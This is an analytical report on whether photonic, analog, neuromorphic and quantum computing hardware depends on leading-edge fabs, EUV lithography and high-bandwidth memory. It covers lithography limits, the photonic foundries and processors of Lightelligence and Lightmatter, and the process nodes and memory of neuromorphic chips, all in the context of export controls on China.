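# Whether photonic, analog, neuromorphic and quantum hardware depends on leading-edge fabs, EUV lithography and high-bandwidth memory

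## The chokepoints and the argument for getting around them

Photonic, analog, neuromorphic and quantum computers do some or all of their calculations without the digital logic of an ordinary processor. Engineers have worked on all four for decades, mostly to save energy or to solve problems that digital machines handle badly. More recently, these computers have become part of the debate about export controls. The United States and its allies restrict the sale to China of advanced artificial-intelligence chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions are effective because such chips depend on a few inputs with very few suppliers, which analysts call chokepoints: leading-edge chip factories (fabs), extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Many unconventional chips are made on older or specialised production lines, and several Chinese economists and executives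 have concluded that a country without access to these inputs could compute with those chips instead.

### What goes into an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of which is matrix multiplication. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with m rows and n columns takes m × n MACs, one for each matrix entry. The entries are the network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A MAC counts as two operations, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 17 million MACs, or 34 million operations, for each vector it multiplies. Makers state a chip's speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The figure means little without the number format, because a multiplier for 4-bit numbers is far smaller than one for 16-bit numbers,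 so more of them fit on a chip.

The research group Epoch AI describes the parts of such a device in a 2026 comparison of Nvidia with the Chinese firm Huawei. The logic die, a piece of silicon of at most about 850 mm², does the arithmetic. It sits beside stacks of memory on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries only dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight memory stacks in this way. Larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws fall evenly over a wafer (the silicon disc that a fab cuts into dies), the share of good dies drops exponentially with die area, so a process that yields 60 percent good dies at 400 mm² would yield about 43 percent at 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is probably why Huawei went from dies of about 665 mm² in its 910C accelerator to about 400 mm² in the newer Ascend 950.

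A logic die holds billions of transistors. Each is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the silicon surface with the gate on top. As engineers shortened the channel, a gate on only one side could no longer stop the current completely, so transistors leaked when they were off. The FinFET raises the channel into a thin upright fin and wraps the gate around three sides. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the ideal fin as tall, narrow and nearly vertical, and notes that such fins become much harder to make as they are packed closer together.

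A process node is a manufacturing generation, such as 28 nm or 5 nm. The number once referred to a length on the chip but no longer measures any one feature, so transistor density is a better way to compare nodes. Mature nodes, at 28 nm and older, use planar transistors. Leading-edge nodes are about 5 nm and below. Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make leading-edge logic in volume.

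### Printing the patterns

A fab prints each layer of a chip by projecting a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest repeating lines that one exposure can print follow a simple rule:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm. Immersion DUV puts a layer of water under the lens, which raises the NA to 1.35. At 193 nm, the theoretical minimum half-pitch is then about 36 nm, which puts lines 72 nm apart. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with an NA of 0.33, lines can theoretically be about 20 nm apart.

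Almost every known material absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) puts the price of one machine at $150 million to $400 million and the number of parts at over 100,000. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. ASML also ships 90 percent of the world's immersion DUV machines, but Chinese fabs have bought many of these and accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024.

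Owners of immersion machines can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by multi-patterning, which builds one layer in several steps. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a recent Huawei phone chip made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, and reconstructed how SMIC probably formed its fins. They think SMIC printed lines 128 nm apart, grew a thin coating on both sides of each line, and then removed the line, leaving two lines of coating in its place. Doing this twice leaves fins 32 nm apart. Each doubling adds deposition and etching steps, which raise the cost and create more chances for error.

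### High-bandwidth memory

A chip's fast arithmetic is of little use if memory can't supply data quickly enough. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. If the chip used each 8-bit weight for only one MAC per read, which counts as two operations, memory could supply enough data for 8 trillion operations a second, less than 1 percent of what the chip can perform. Operators raise this by processing many users' requests together, so that each read of a weight serves them all, but memory bandwidth still largely determines how fast a language model produces text.

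High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem by stacking memory dies and linking them to the processor through thousands of short wires. Three companies dominate the market. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), South Korea's SK Hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and America's Micron 18 percent. The United States tightened its controls on HBM for China in December 2024. In October 2026, CXMT, China's largest maker of conventional memory, was about to start limited production of a type called HBM3E. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips met specification, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own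 without naming a source.

Epoch AI regards HBM as the tightest limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, half of them with a slower type of memory, and that together they will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its share could stay near 1 percent through 2028. Any substitute for the conventional chip therefore has to address memory as well as logic.

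### Four other ways to compute

A photonic accelerator does arithmetic with light. The chip encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of laser light and guides the light through channels in the silicon to components that dim the beams or make them interfere. Detectors add the results by turning the light into current. The weights are the settings of the optical components. Electronic circuits apply those settings, generally after fetching them from ordinary digital memory.

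Analog in-memory computing uses electric current or charge to compute. Usually, each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance G, and applying a voltage V to the cell produces a current G × V. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire, so the column computes a sum of many products at once without moving the weights. Like photonic chips, analog in-memory chips need digital-to-analog converters (DACs) for their inputs and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) for their outputs.

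Neuromorphic chips take their organisation from nervous systems. Many small cores exchange brief signals, called spikes, and each core works mainly when a spike arrives. Some designs compute with charge that builds up on a capacitor until it crosses a threshold. Many others are entirely digital and use the same physics as a conventional processor, but differ in layout and timing. The weights are stored in memory inside or beside each core.

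A quantum computer uses precisely timed pulses to change the joint state of its qubits, which may be superconducting circuits, trapped ions, single photons or other systems. In quantum machine learning schemes, the adjustable numbers are the angles of the operations, and a conventional computer stores and updates them. The quantum computer itself has no bank of weights in the usual sense. Most quantum computers are intended for other work, such as simulating molecules, so they are the least direct replacement for an AI accelerator.

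### The case for a way around

A digital chip gains power by packing in more transistors, so it depends on the finest lithography. An optical channel can't shrink in the same way because its width has to stay close to the wavelength of the light inside it, a few hundred nanometres, which older DUV machines can easily print. An analog memory cell multiplies with a handful of devices, where a digital multiplier takes hundreds of transistors or more. The cell also stores the weight, so the weight doesn't have to be fetched from HBM. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic and consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which these devices do well. *Controlling Light*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts matrix multiplication at over 90 percent of the operations a trained network performs. If all this holds in a working machine, an old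 fab could do the work of a new one, and restrictions on EUV machines and HBM would protect much less than their designers intended.

Yichen Shen, who heads the photonic computing firm Lightelligence, made roughly this case in 2020. He said photonic chips do not depend much on the manufacturing process, so his company could use 28 nm electronics to get the effect of 7 nm electronics. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas makes a strategic version of the argument, that China will probably invest where controls are weak or absent, such as in neuromorphic computing. He notes that the Chinese carmaker BYD came to lead in electric cars without mastering the combustion engine. He also cites IBM and Bell Labs, which invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s, when ordinary optical lithography seemed near its limit. This last example works against the argument, because X-ray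 lithography lost to optical lithography, which kept improving, as Harithas notes of DUV.

The best-known claim about EUV comes from Sintone, a Beijing firm that planned a production line for photonic chips. According to Chinese media reports cited in CSIS's *Controlling Light*, its president said China could make such chips at home because making them doesn't require an EUV machine. Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said in March 2023 that the line would be ready that year, and claimed calculation speed and information capacity more than 1,000 times higher than today's silicon chips. She thought photonics would let China "change lanes and overtake". CSIS could not establish the status of the line. It thought photonic chips were unlikely to replace electronic ones any time soon, since the two work together and optical processors handle only a narrow range of calculations,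 and it judged practical optical computing to be possibly decades away. Still, it took seriously the possibility that photonics combined with older electronics might beat an all-electronic system at certain AI tasks. Its evidence was largely companies' and researchers' claims about the performance of their own chips, including one from Tsinghua University that SMIC reportedly made on a 180 nm line and that its developers tested on computer vision.

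Chinese institutions have kept up the effort. On 10 June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University launched the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems, which Stan (2026) describes in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* as a joint project with Lightelligence. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to more computing power, with advantages in bandwidth, delay and energy use. Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, also reports his caveat that researchers must overcome fundamental scientific problems before the technology reaches its theoretical performance. The caveat deserves some weight because the head of a new laboratory has good reason to be optimistic about its subject.

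### Two tests

Sintone's claim is plausible but proves little, because conventional digital chips can also be made without EUV machines. Chips at 28 nm don't need them, and SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made without them in 2022. Whether unconventional hardware offers a real way around the controls depends on two further questions.

The complete-system test is whether the whole working computer avoids leading-edge fabs, EUV and HBM. Even if a photonic or analog part comes from an old production line, the rest of the machine may not. That includes the control chips, the converters, the memory that holds the model, and the package that joins everything. According to CSIS, the American firm Lightmatter reportedly made its photonics at 90 nm but supported them with 12 nm electronics, which use FinFETs and are well beyond what a mature line can make.

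Avoiding the chokepoints counts as a gain from a new technology only if the system also beats an ordinary digital chip from the same production line. This same-line test is needed because a fab that can make photonic or analog chips at 28 nm can generally make digital accelerators at 28 nm as well.

For China, the digital alternative now extends well below 28 nm. Epoch AI puts SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre using immersion DUV alone, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Ahmad and Wagner say N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, but trails it in cost and maturity. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also ranks N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. For SMIC's 5 nm work, Fedasiuk and Torres cite costs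 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and yields as low as 20 percent. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts think going further with DUV is unlikely to pay. Immersion DUV machines may become easier to get. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) mentions reports that a Chinese-made system has entered mass production.

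The volume of China's production is less certain. Nikkei's sources, cited by Design & Reuse (2026), put its output at the 7 and 5 nm levels at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want tighter controls, calculate that the immersion machines China bought in 2024 alone could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers. Even if Nikkei's figure is monthly, actual output is at most a tenth of that, which suggests that their calculation gives the maximum the scanners could support and that other factors limit production. Hua Hong, the country's second foundry, should add only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm lines, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip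 race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. A useful accelerator made on a 28 nm or 90 nm line would avoid that shortage, provided that its supporting electronics did not need 7 nm wafers.

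## Which foundries and lithography built photonic chips have used

Fabs have made photonic chips on old equipment for more than a decade, mostly for optical links in data centres. Photonic computing uses the same production lines, so its manufacturing record is fairly good evidence of what the optical parts need. The record also shows how much conventional electronics a working processor has needed alongside them.

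### How a fab makes a photonic chip

Most photonic processors are built on silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers, which have a thin film of crystalline silicon on a layer of silicon dioxide. Silicon has a much higher refractive index than the oxide, so a narrow strip of silicon, called a waveguide, can confine light and carry it around the chip as a wire carries current.

*A 25 Gb/s Silicon Photonics Platform* (2012) describes how the Institute of Microelectronics (IME) in Singapore made photonic chips. IME started with 200 mm wafers with a 220 nm silicon film. It etched trenches 60 nm deep to make grating couplers, which pass light between the chip and an optical fibre, and then etched the waveguides. It patterned all these etched structures using lithography with 248 nm light, the older kind of DUV. Next it implanted dopants to form modulators, in which a voltage changes the number of charge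 carriers in the silicon and so the phase of the light. Silicon is transparent to the infrared light these chips use, so IME grew germanium in selected spots to serve as photodetectors. Finally, it added two layers of aluminium wiring.

A small heater beside a waveguide can also adjust the light's phase, because silicon's refractive index changes with temperature. According to *Roadmapping the next generation of silicon photonics* (Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2024), every foundry platform offers heaters. Heaters add no optical loss, but they take 1 to 10 microseconds to respond and use considerable power. The laser is usually a separate part, since silicon emits light very poorly. According to *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers make lasers from compounds such as indium phosphide, then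 package them beside the silicon chip or bond the material onto it.

### What the light demands of the lithography

Finer lithography would do little to shrink silicon photonic chips. These chips mostly use light with a wavelength of 1,310 or 1,550 nm, and silicon's refractive index of about 3.5 shortens the 1,550 nm light to about 450 nm inside the waveguide. Shekhar and colleagues therefore doubt that silicon waveguides can shrink much below today's 400 to 500 nm. The gaps between waveguides take up even more room, because light leaks between waveguides that are too close together.

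DUV tools can print features well below that width. In air, a lens can't have an NA above 1, so the half-pitch rule gives a theoretical limit of 62 nm for 248 nm light and 48 nm for dry 193 nm light, though practical limits are coarser. The microrings in *Photon pair generation from compact silicon microring resonators using microwatt-level pump powers* (2015) sat 200 nm from the neighbouring waveguide, which met IME's recommended minimum. *Design automation of photonic resonator weights* gives a minimum feature size of 65 nm for 193 nm lithography, a size dry optics can reach. Doping is even less demanding, since the implanted regions in the microring chips began 900 nm from the edge of the waveguide.

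Foundries use immersion lithography for photonic designs with very small details. AIM Photonics, an American research foundry, uses 193 nm immersion lithography on its 300 mm line. According to *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* (2019), that process can produce features 40 nm across, which suited the irregular, computer-designed shapes that split and sort light. AIM has also used immersion for simpler work whose dimensions don't strictly require it. The waveguides in *Low-Crosstalk, Silicon-Fabricated Optical Waveguides for Laser Delivery to Matter Qubits* (2024) were 500 nm wide and narrowed to 100 nm at the edge of the chip.

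Making photonic devices to accurate dimensions is harder than making their features small. *Light-Sound Interaction in Nanoscale Silicon Waveguides* (2016) reports that an extra nanometre of width in a silicon waveguide shifts a device's working wavelength by 1 nm, and an extra nanometre of height shifts it by 2 nm. The thickness of the standard 220 nm film has a standard deviation of 2 nm, according to *Design automation of photonic resonator weights*. A thickness error of one standard deviation can therefore shift the wavelength by 4 nm, and two devices of identical design will behave differently.

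Heaters can correct such errors, but they use power for as long as the chip runs. *Fabrication-Robust Silicon Photonic Devices in Standard Sub-Micron Silicon-on-Insulator Processes* (2022) uses wider waveguides, whose behaviour depends less on their exact width, to reduce the need for heaters. Jayatilleka, Frish and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Fabrication Trimming of Silicon Photonic Ring Resonators at Wafer-Scale*, made the correction permanent. They implanted germanium in part of each microring, then annealed that part with an on-chip heater until the ring reached the right wavelength. Across a 300 mm wafer, they brought rings to within 0.032 nm of the target, less than a hundredth of the 4 nm error.

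Rough edges cause a different problem by scattering light out of the waveguide. *Towards large-scale programmable silicon photonic chip for signal processing* puts the typical loss at about 2 decibels per centimetre, or 37 percent of the light. A stronger laser has to make up for the array's losses. *Deep UV photolithography enhanced geometric homogeneity for low loss photonic crystal waveguides* (2021) attributes lower scattering to the more uniform shapes from a foundry's DUV tools and to smoother etching. Going from 200 to 300 mm wafers also makes waveguide width and height about twice as uniform, according to *Light-Sound Interaction in Nanoscale Silicon Waveguides*. Photonics thus benefits somewhat from newer DUV lines, though nothing reviewed here shows a need for EUV.

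### The foundries and their processes

GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, has two processes for silicon photonics, 90WG and 45CLO (also written 45SPCLO). The analyst Patel (2022), in *GlobalFoundries Fotonix, The Leading Silicon Photonics Foundry For Co-packaged Optics And Processing*, ranked the company ahead of TSMC and Intel in this field. The 45 nm process puts optical devices and transistors on the same 300 mm wafer, so a designer can place the circuits that drive and read the optics right beside them. Moyer, in *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics*, writes that the process is unsuitable for large digital designs because 45 nm transistors are slower and much less dense than FinFETs. A photonic processor with a lot of control logic or memory would need another chip. The process also still needs an external laser.

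Chaudhury, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits*, used the 45 nm process for a small test chip that multiplies with microrings. A voltage sets how much light passes for each input, and a heater sets the weight. The voltage can change the ring's response more than 25 billion times a second, while the heater can change it only some tens of thousands of times. The chip used 2.22 picojoules per bit for each multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). The designers want a large version to use only tens of femtojoules per MAC, so the design has to become far more efficient even though it is already closely integrated.

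The Belgian research centre imec offers iSiPP50G, a silicon photonics platform that outside designers can use by sharing wafers. Imec still does some of its photonics work on 200 mm wafers. *A Heterogeneous 200 mm Silicon Nitride Photonics Platform for Visible-to-Near-Infrared Applications* (2026) describes devices from its pilot line with silicon nitride and amorphous silicon waveguides. An old line can print the right shapes but still miss the intended film thickness. The amorphous silicon film was supposed to be 220 nm thick and came out between 205 and 230 nm.

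Advanced Micro Foundry (AMF) in Singapore grew out of IME's photonics work. Tower Semiconductor's PH18 is a 180 nm-generation process. TSMC also makes photonics, and Patel listed Cisco as a customer in 2022. Optical links are the main business for all of these foundries, and computing is a sideline.

Thin-film lithium niobate, which the German firm Q.ANT uses for its processors, makes very fast modulators because its refractive index changes directly in response to a voltage. Ordinary fabs are reluctant to process it because lithium contaminates silicon transistors. Shekhar and colleagues regard attaching finished lithium niobate modulators to silicon chips as the practical solution. They also note that wafers of modulator materials generally measure 150 mm or less, compared with 200 or 300 mm for silicon-on-insulator wafers. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports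 a device with two such modulators, a laser and a light receiver that can implement a whole network layer. The device demonstrates the material, but at 0.12 trillion operations a second it is far from competing with a data-centre chip.

China also has a domestic line. Li (2026) reports in *8 英寸硅光核心工艺公开 国产光子芯片研发实现降本提速* that a state-backed institute in Xi'an has run a 200 mm silicon photonics line since 2025, with DUV lithography, ion implantation and germanium growth all on site. The institute opened its silicon nitride process to outside customers in August 2026. Chinese start-ups had previously depended on foreign foundries, where each round of development took 12 months and cost over 3 million yuan. The institute estimates that its line cuts this to two or three months and less than a third of the cost. The line is for prototypes and small batches, mainly of chips for optical links, but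 it removes much of the doubt about whether China can make the optical part of a photonic processor domestically.

### Printing photonic wafers without DUV

In June 2026 the Hangzhou start-up Prinano claimed that it could do without DUV machines as well. Its method, nanoimprint lithography, presses a template into a soft coating on the wafer. Prinano said that it and Shenzhen Litra Technology had validated mass production of photonic chips on 200 mm wafers at about a tenth of the cost of DUV, according to *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026). TrendForce's *China's Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) lists the machine's claimed specifications as lines finer than 10 nm and alignment between layers to better than 100 nm. Prinano is targeting optical links, sensors and lidar, and has no plans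 for processors or AI chips.

Nanoimprint lithography is a reasonable fit for photonic chips because they often have fewer than ten layers, whereas a processor needs dozens in near-perfect alignment. European researchers had already tried the method on waveguides for lidar, according to *High potential of nanoimprint lithography for LiDAR application* (2024). Its use in production is more doubtful. Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) points out that a template copies its flaws at full size, so a 20 nm defect prints as 20 nm. Optical lithography shrinks the pattern fourfold and would reduce the same defect to 5 nm. Contact also wears the template out, and engineers can't yet predict how long one will last.

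Prinano hasn't published its yield, shipments, orders or any independent test data, according to Kuai Keji's *完全绕开ASML深紫外光刻路线！国产真空气压式晶圆级纳米压印光刻机成本降至DUV 1/10* (2026). The article also cites a caution from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the real cost depends on throughput, templates, defects and how well the step fits the rest of the process. Prinano delivered its first chipmaking tool only in August 2025 (van Gerven, *China’s Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*, 2025). Until there are production figures, the one-tenth cost is best treated as a sales claim. Even if it holds, it applies only to the optical wafer, and the control chip beside it would still come from a conventional fab with conventional lithography.

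### The two processors of April 2025

In April 2025, papers in *Nature* described two photonic processors that were much larger and more complete than most earlier laboratory devices. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) compare the two processors in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. These researchers work for Lightelligence, which built one of the processors.

Lightelligence's PACE has a 64 × 64 array of optical modulators among more than 16,000 photonic components. A 28 nm control chip sits face to face with the photonic chip, which puts the control circuits within micrometres of the optics. Dumé (2025) explains the operation in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*. Each of 64 inputs is either light or dark. Detectors add up the weighted light, and electronics compare each sum with an 8-bit threshold. This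 produces a new pattern of light and dark, which is fed back in as input until the pattern stops changing.

This loop suits Ising problems, in which the task is to find the best joint setting for many two-way switches that influence one another. Some logistics problems take this form. The machine adds controlled noise so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor answer. According to Liu and colleagues, PACE takes 3 nanoseconds per cycle, computes with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits, and finishes about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Dumé reports a speedup of 500 times and a time of 5 nanoseconds. That time probably refers to a single step, because at 3 nanoseconds per cycle it is hardly long enough for a full solution.

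PACE's speed comes from low delay. Its 64 × 64 array performs 4,096 MACs per pass, so at one pass every 3 nanoseconds it reaches about 2.7 TOPS with one-bit inputs. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs hundreds of times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. PACE is also older than its publication date suggests. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) dates PACE's release to 2021 and mentions a successor from March 2025, a plug-in card with a 128 × 128 array.

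Lightmatter's neural-network processor combines four photonic cores, each with a 128 × 128 array, and 12 nm control chips in one package. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the six chips contain a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, or 50,000 transistors per photonic component. Some of that circuitry keeps every optical element stable as the temperature changes. The processor performs 65.5 TOPS in a 16-bit block format, or about 500 million passes a second through each core. It uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power.

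The block format compensates for the limited precision of analog hardware. Numbers in a block share one scale factor, based on the largest of them, so the converters only have to handle a narrow range of values. The hardware also amplifies the analog result before the ADC reads it, which preserves small differences that would otherwise be lost, although very large values may then exceed the ADC's range.

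With this method, the processor ran the image network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that learned to play Atari games. On CIFAR-10, a standard test that involves sorting small pictures into ten categories, ResNet-18 was 97.8 percent as accurate as it was in 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining. These networks are much smaller than current language models. The test server also relied on two Intel processors to host up to eight photonic ones.

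There is less evidence about where the optical chips were made. Lightelligence mentions a commercial production line for PACE without naming the foundry or the photonic process, so the 28 nm figure describes only the control chip. Patel wrote in 2022 that Lightmatter made its tensor cores with GlobalFoundries' 90WG process, which agrees with the 90 nm figure from CSIS. He expected Lightmatter's next product to move to the 45 nm process. Lightmatter has described a close relationship with GlobalFoundries, but in an announcement about its optical links. The 90 nm and 45 nm processes would both be mature, and neither would need EUV.

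PACE uses electronics from a mature node, but it solves optimisation problems with binary inputs. Lightmatter's processor, which ran recognisable AI models, needed 12 nm FinFET chips. A neural-network processor might still be able to use 28 nm control chips, but Lightmatter's does not.

### A processor on imec's platform

Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) used a shared wafer run on iSiPP50G to make the chip in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. The chip has nine inputs, each with its own colour of light, and three outputs. Modulators at the crossings dim the light according to the weights. The chip fits in a standard rack unit with separate amplifiers, converters and a programmable electronic chip, and ordinary machine-learning software can control it.

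In a single pass, the results of a matrix multiplication were off by about 19 percent. Averaging four passes reduced the error to 11 percent but slowed the computation, and with further averaging the error levelled off near 3 percent. Before deployment, the team trained its networks to tolerate this noise. The system recognised 98.1 percent of handwritten digits in the MNIST test with averaging and 91 percent without. It classified 72 percent of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 images correctly, and moving just the last layer to digital hardware raised this by 6 percent.

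Loading new weights takes 62 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network has about 212,000 weights and the 9 × 3 array holds 27, so loading every weight once would take about eight minutes. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay mostly to the control electronics, which a redesign could speed up, and they keep each set of weights in place for many inputs in a row. Even so, the eight-minute load time suggests that an array this small is far from able to serve a large model.

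Meyer and colleagues project that the present array would draw 2.5 watts and deliver 0.022 TOPS per watt. By Nvidia's figures, which assume the chip can skip zeros, its H200 reaches about 5.65 TOPS per watt with 8-bit numbers, roughly 250 times as much. Lightmatter's processor manages about 0.82 in its own 16-bit format. Meyer and colleagues expect larger arrays to be more efficient, because the number of MACs grows with the square of the array's width while the number of converters grows only in proportion to it. They calculate that a 32 × 32 array with four colours of light per input could reach 8.2 TOPS. Loss and noise would also have to stay under control at that size, and results from their small chip can't establish whether they would.

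The successful wafer run is good evidence that the line can make the device, and its process is open to any paying customer. Neither the run nor the comparison with the H200, a leading-edge chip, shows whether the device would pass the same-line test. For that test, the relevant comparison is with a digital accelerator made on the 28 nm or 12 nm line that makes the photonic processor's control chips.

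## Which process nodes neuromorphic chips have used

Neuromorphic chips span a much wider range of nodes than photonic chips, from 180 nm to a process that uses EUV. A digital neuromorphic chip shrinks on a newer node like any other processor, unlike a waveguide. Intel, IBM and the SpiNNaker team each moved to a newer node when they built a later generation of their chips.

Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Darwin3*, compare fourteen neuromorphic chips. The table combines their figures with those of the chips' developers.

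| Chip | Year | Node and foundry | Die area | Neurons or cores | On-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2011 | 130 nm, UMC | 102 mm² | 18 cores | 1.8 MB |
| BrainScaleS-2 | – | 65 nm | – | 512 neurons | – |
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 28 nm | 430 mm² | 1 million neurons | 32 MB for synapses |
| Loihi | 2018 | 14 nm, Intel | 60 mm² | 128 cores, 131,000 neurons | 26 MB |
| Tianjic | 2019 (paper) | 28 nm | – | – | – |
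| Loihi 2 | 2021 | Intel 4 (EUV), Intel | 31 mm² | 128 cores, 1 million neurons | 24 MB |
| Darwin3 | 2022 | 22 nm, GlobalFoundries | 359 mm² | 575 cores, 2.35 million neurons | – |
| NorthPole | 2023 (paper) | 12 nm | – | – | – |
| SpiNNaker2 | 2026 (paper) | 22 nm, GlobalFoundries | 102 mm² | 152 cores, 150,000 neurons | 19.8 MB |

The memory figures for the two Loihi chips cover only their neuron cores. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) lists the chips at 33 and 31 MB, which may include other memory. It also lists Loihi 2's area as 60 mm², but Intel gives 31 mm².

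Zhejiang University and a neighbouring research centre in Hangzhou, China, designed Darwin3 and later combined many of the chips in their DarwinWafer system. Darwin3 is made on a non-Chinese process from GlobalFoundries.

### Digital neurons and their memory

Many of these chips simulate a simplified neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. Schegolev, Bastrakova and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, give its update rule as

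V[t] = λV[t−1] + WX[t] − S[t]V_th

V is the neuron's potential at time step t, λ is a leak factor below 1, X is the set of incoming spikes, W holds the weights and V_th is the threshold. S is 1 if the potential has passed the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a neuron loses some of its potential when it fires. A digital chip can compute this with multiplications, additions and a comparison. Eleven of the fourteen chips in Ma and colleagues' comparison are digital. The other three, including BrainScaleS-2, are partly analog and use 65 nm or 180 nm processes.

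In a digital design, a neuron is little more than a few stored numbers. When a spike arrives, the core looks up which of its neurons should receive it, fetches the weights of those connections (the synapses) and adds them to the neurons' inputs. The amount of memory on a chip therefore mainly determines how large a network it can hold. That memory is SRAM, which fabs build from the same kind of transistors as the logic, usually six per bit.

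Most of the SpiNNaker chip's 100 million transistors are in 55 SRAM blocks of 32 KB each, according to eeNews Europe's *A million ARM cores to host brain simulator*. At six transistors per bit, those blocks need about 85 million transistors. By the same calculation, memory uses about 60 percent of the transistors in Loihi and about half in Loihi 2.

Digital neuromorphic chips therefore gain from a new node as conventional chips do. They have no built-in advantage in the same-line test, because they multiply and add with the same circuits as any digital accelerator from that line. They can gain an advantage only by doing fewer operations or moving less data.

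### What the node gave Loihi 2

Intel had a strong reason to want denser chips. Loihi uses no external memory chips, so a bigger network needs more Loihi chips, according to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*. Intel concluded that the technology would be economic only if each chip could hold much more. Early users also kept running out of the SRAM in each core, according to The Next Platform's *A First Look at Intel’s Next-Level Neuromorphic Engine*.

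Loihi 2 has about 1 million neurons in 31 mm², compared with about 131,000 in 60 mm² for Loihi. That is about 15 times as many neurons per square millimetre.

The new node accounts for only a small part of the gain in neurons per square millimetre. Loihi has 2.1 billion transistors, or 35 million per square millimetre. Loihi 2 has 2.3 billion, or 74 million per square millimetre, a density 2.1 times as high. The remaining factor of about 7 comes from using fewer transistors per neuron. Loihi set aside fixed blocks of memory for each purpose and 24 bytes for every neuron. Each Loihi 2 core can divide its memory as the program requires, and the most common neuron model needs only a quarter as much memory per neuron. Intel notes that users can fit in more neurons by making them less precise or by taking memory from other functions.

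The neuron count overstates the improvement for AI, because a network's weights are stored in its synapses. The maximum number of synapses fell from 128 million on Loihi to 120 million on Loihi 2. Synapses per square millimetre rose by a factor of 1.8, slightly less than transistor density. Loihi 2 can also compress connections that follow a pattern. This raises the effective capacity by a factor of 17 for some convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, but it helps much less when a network's weights are all different.

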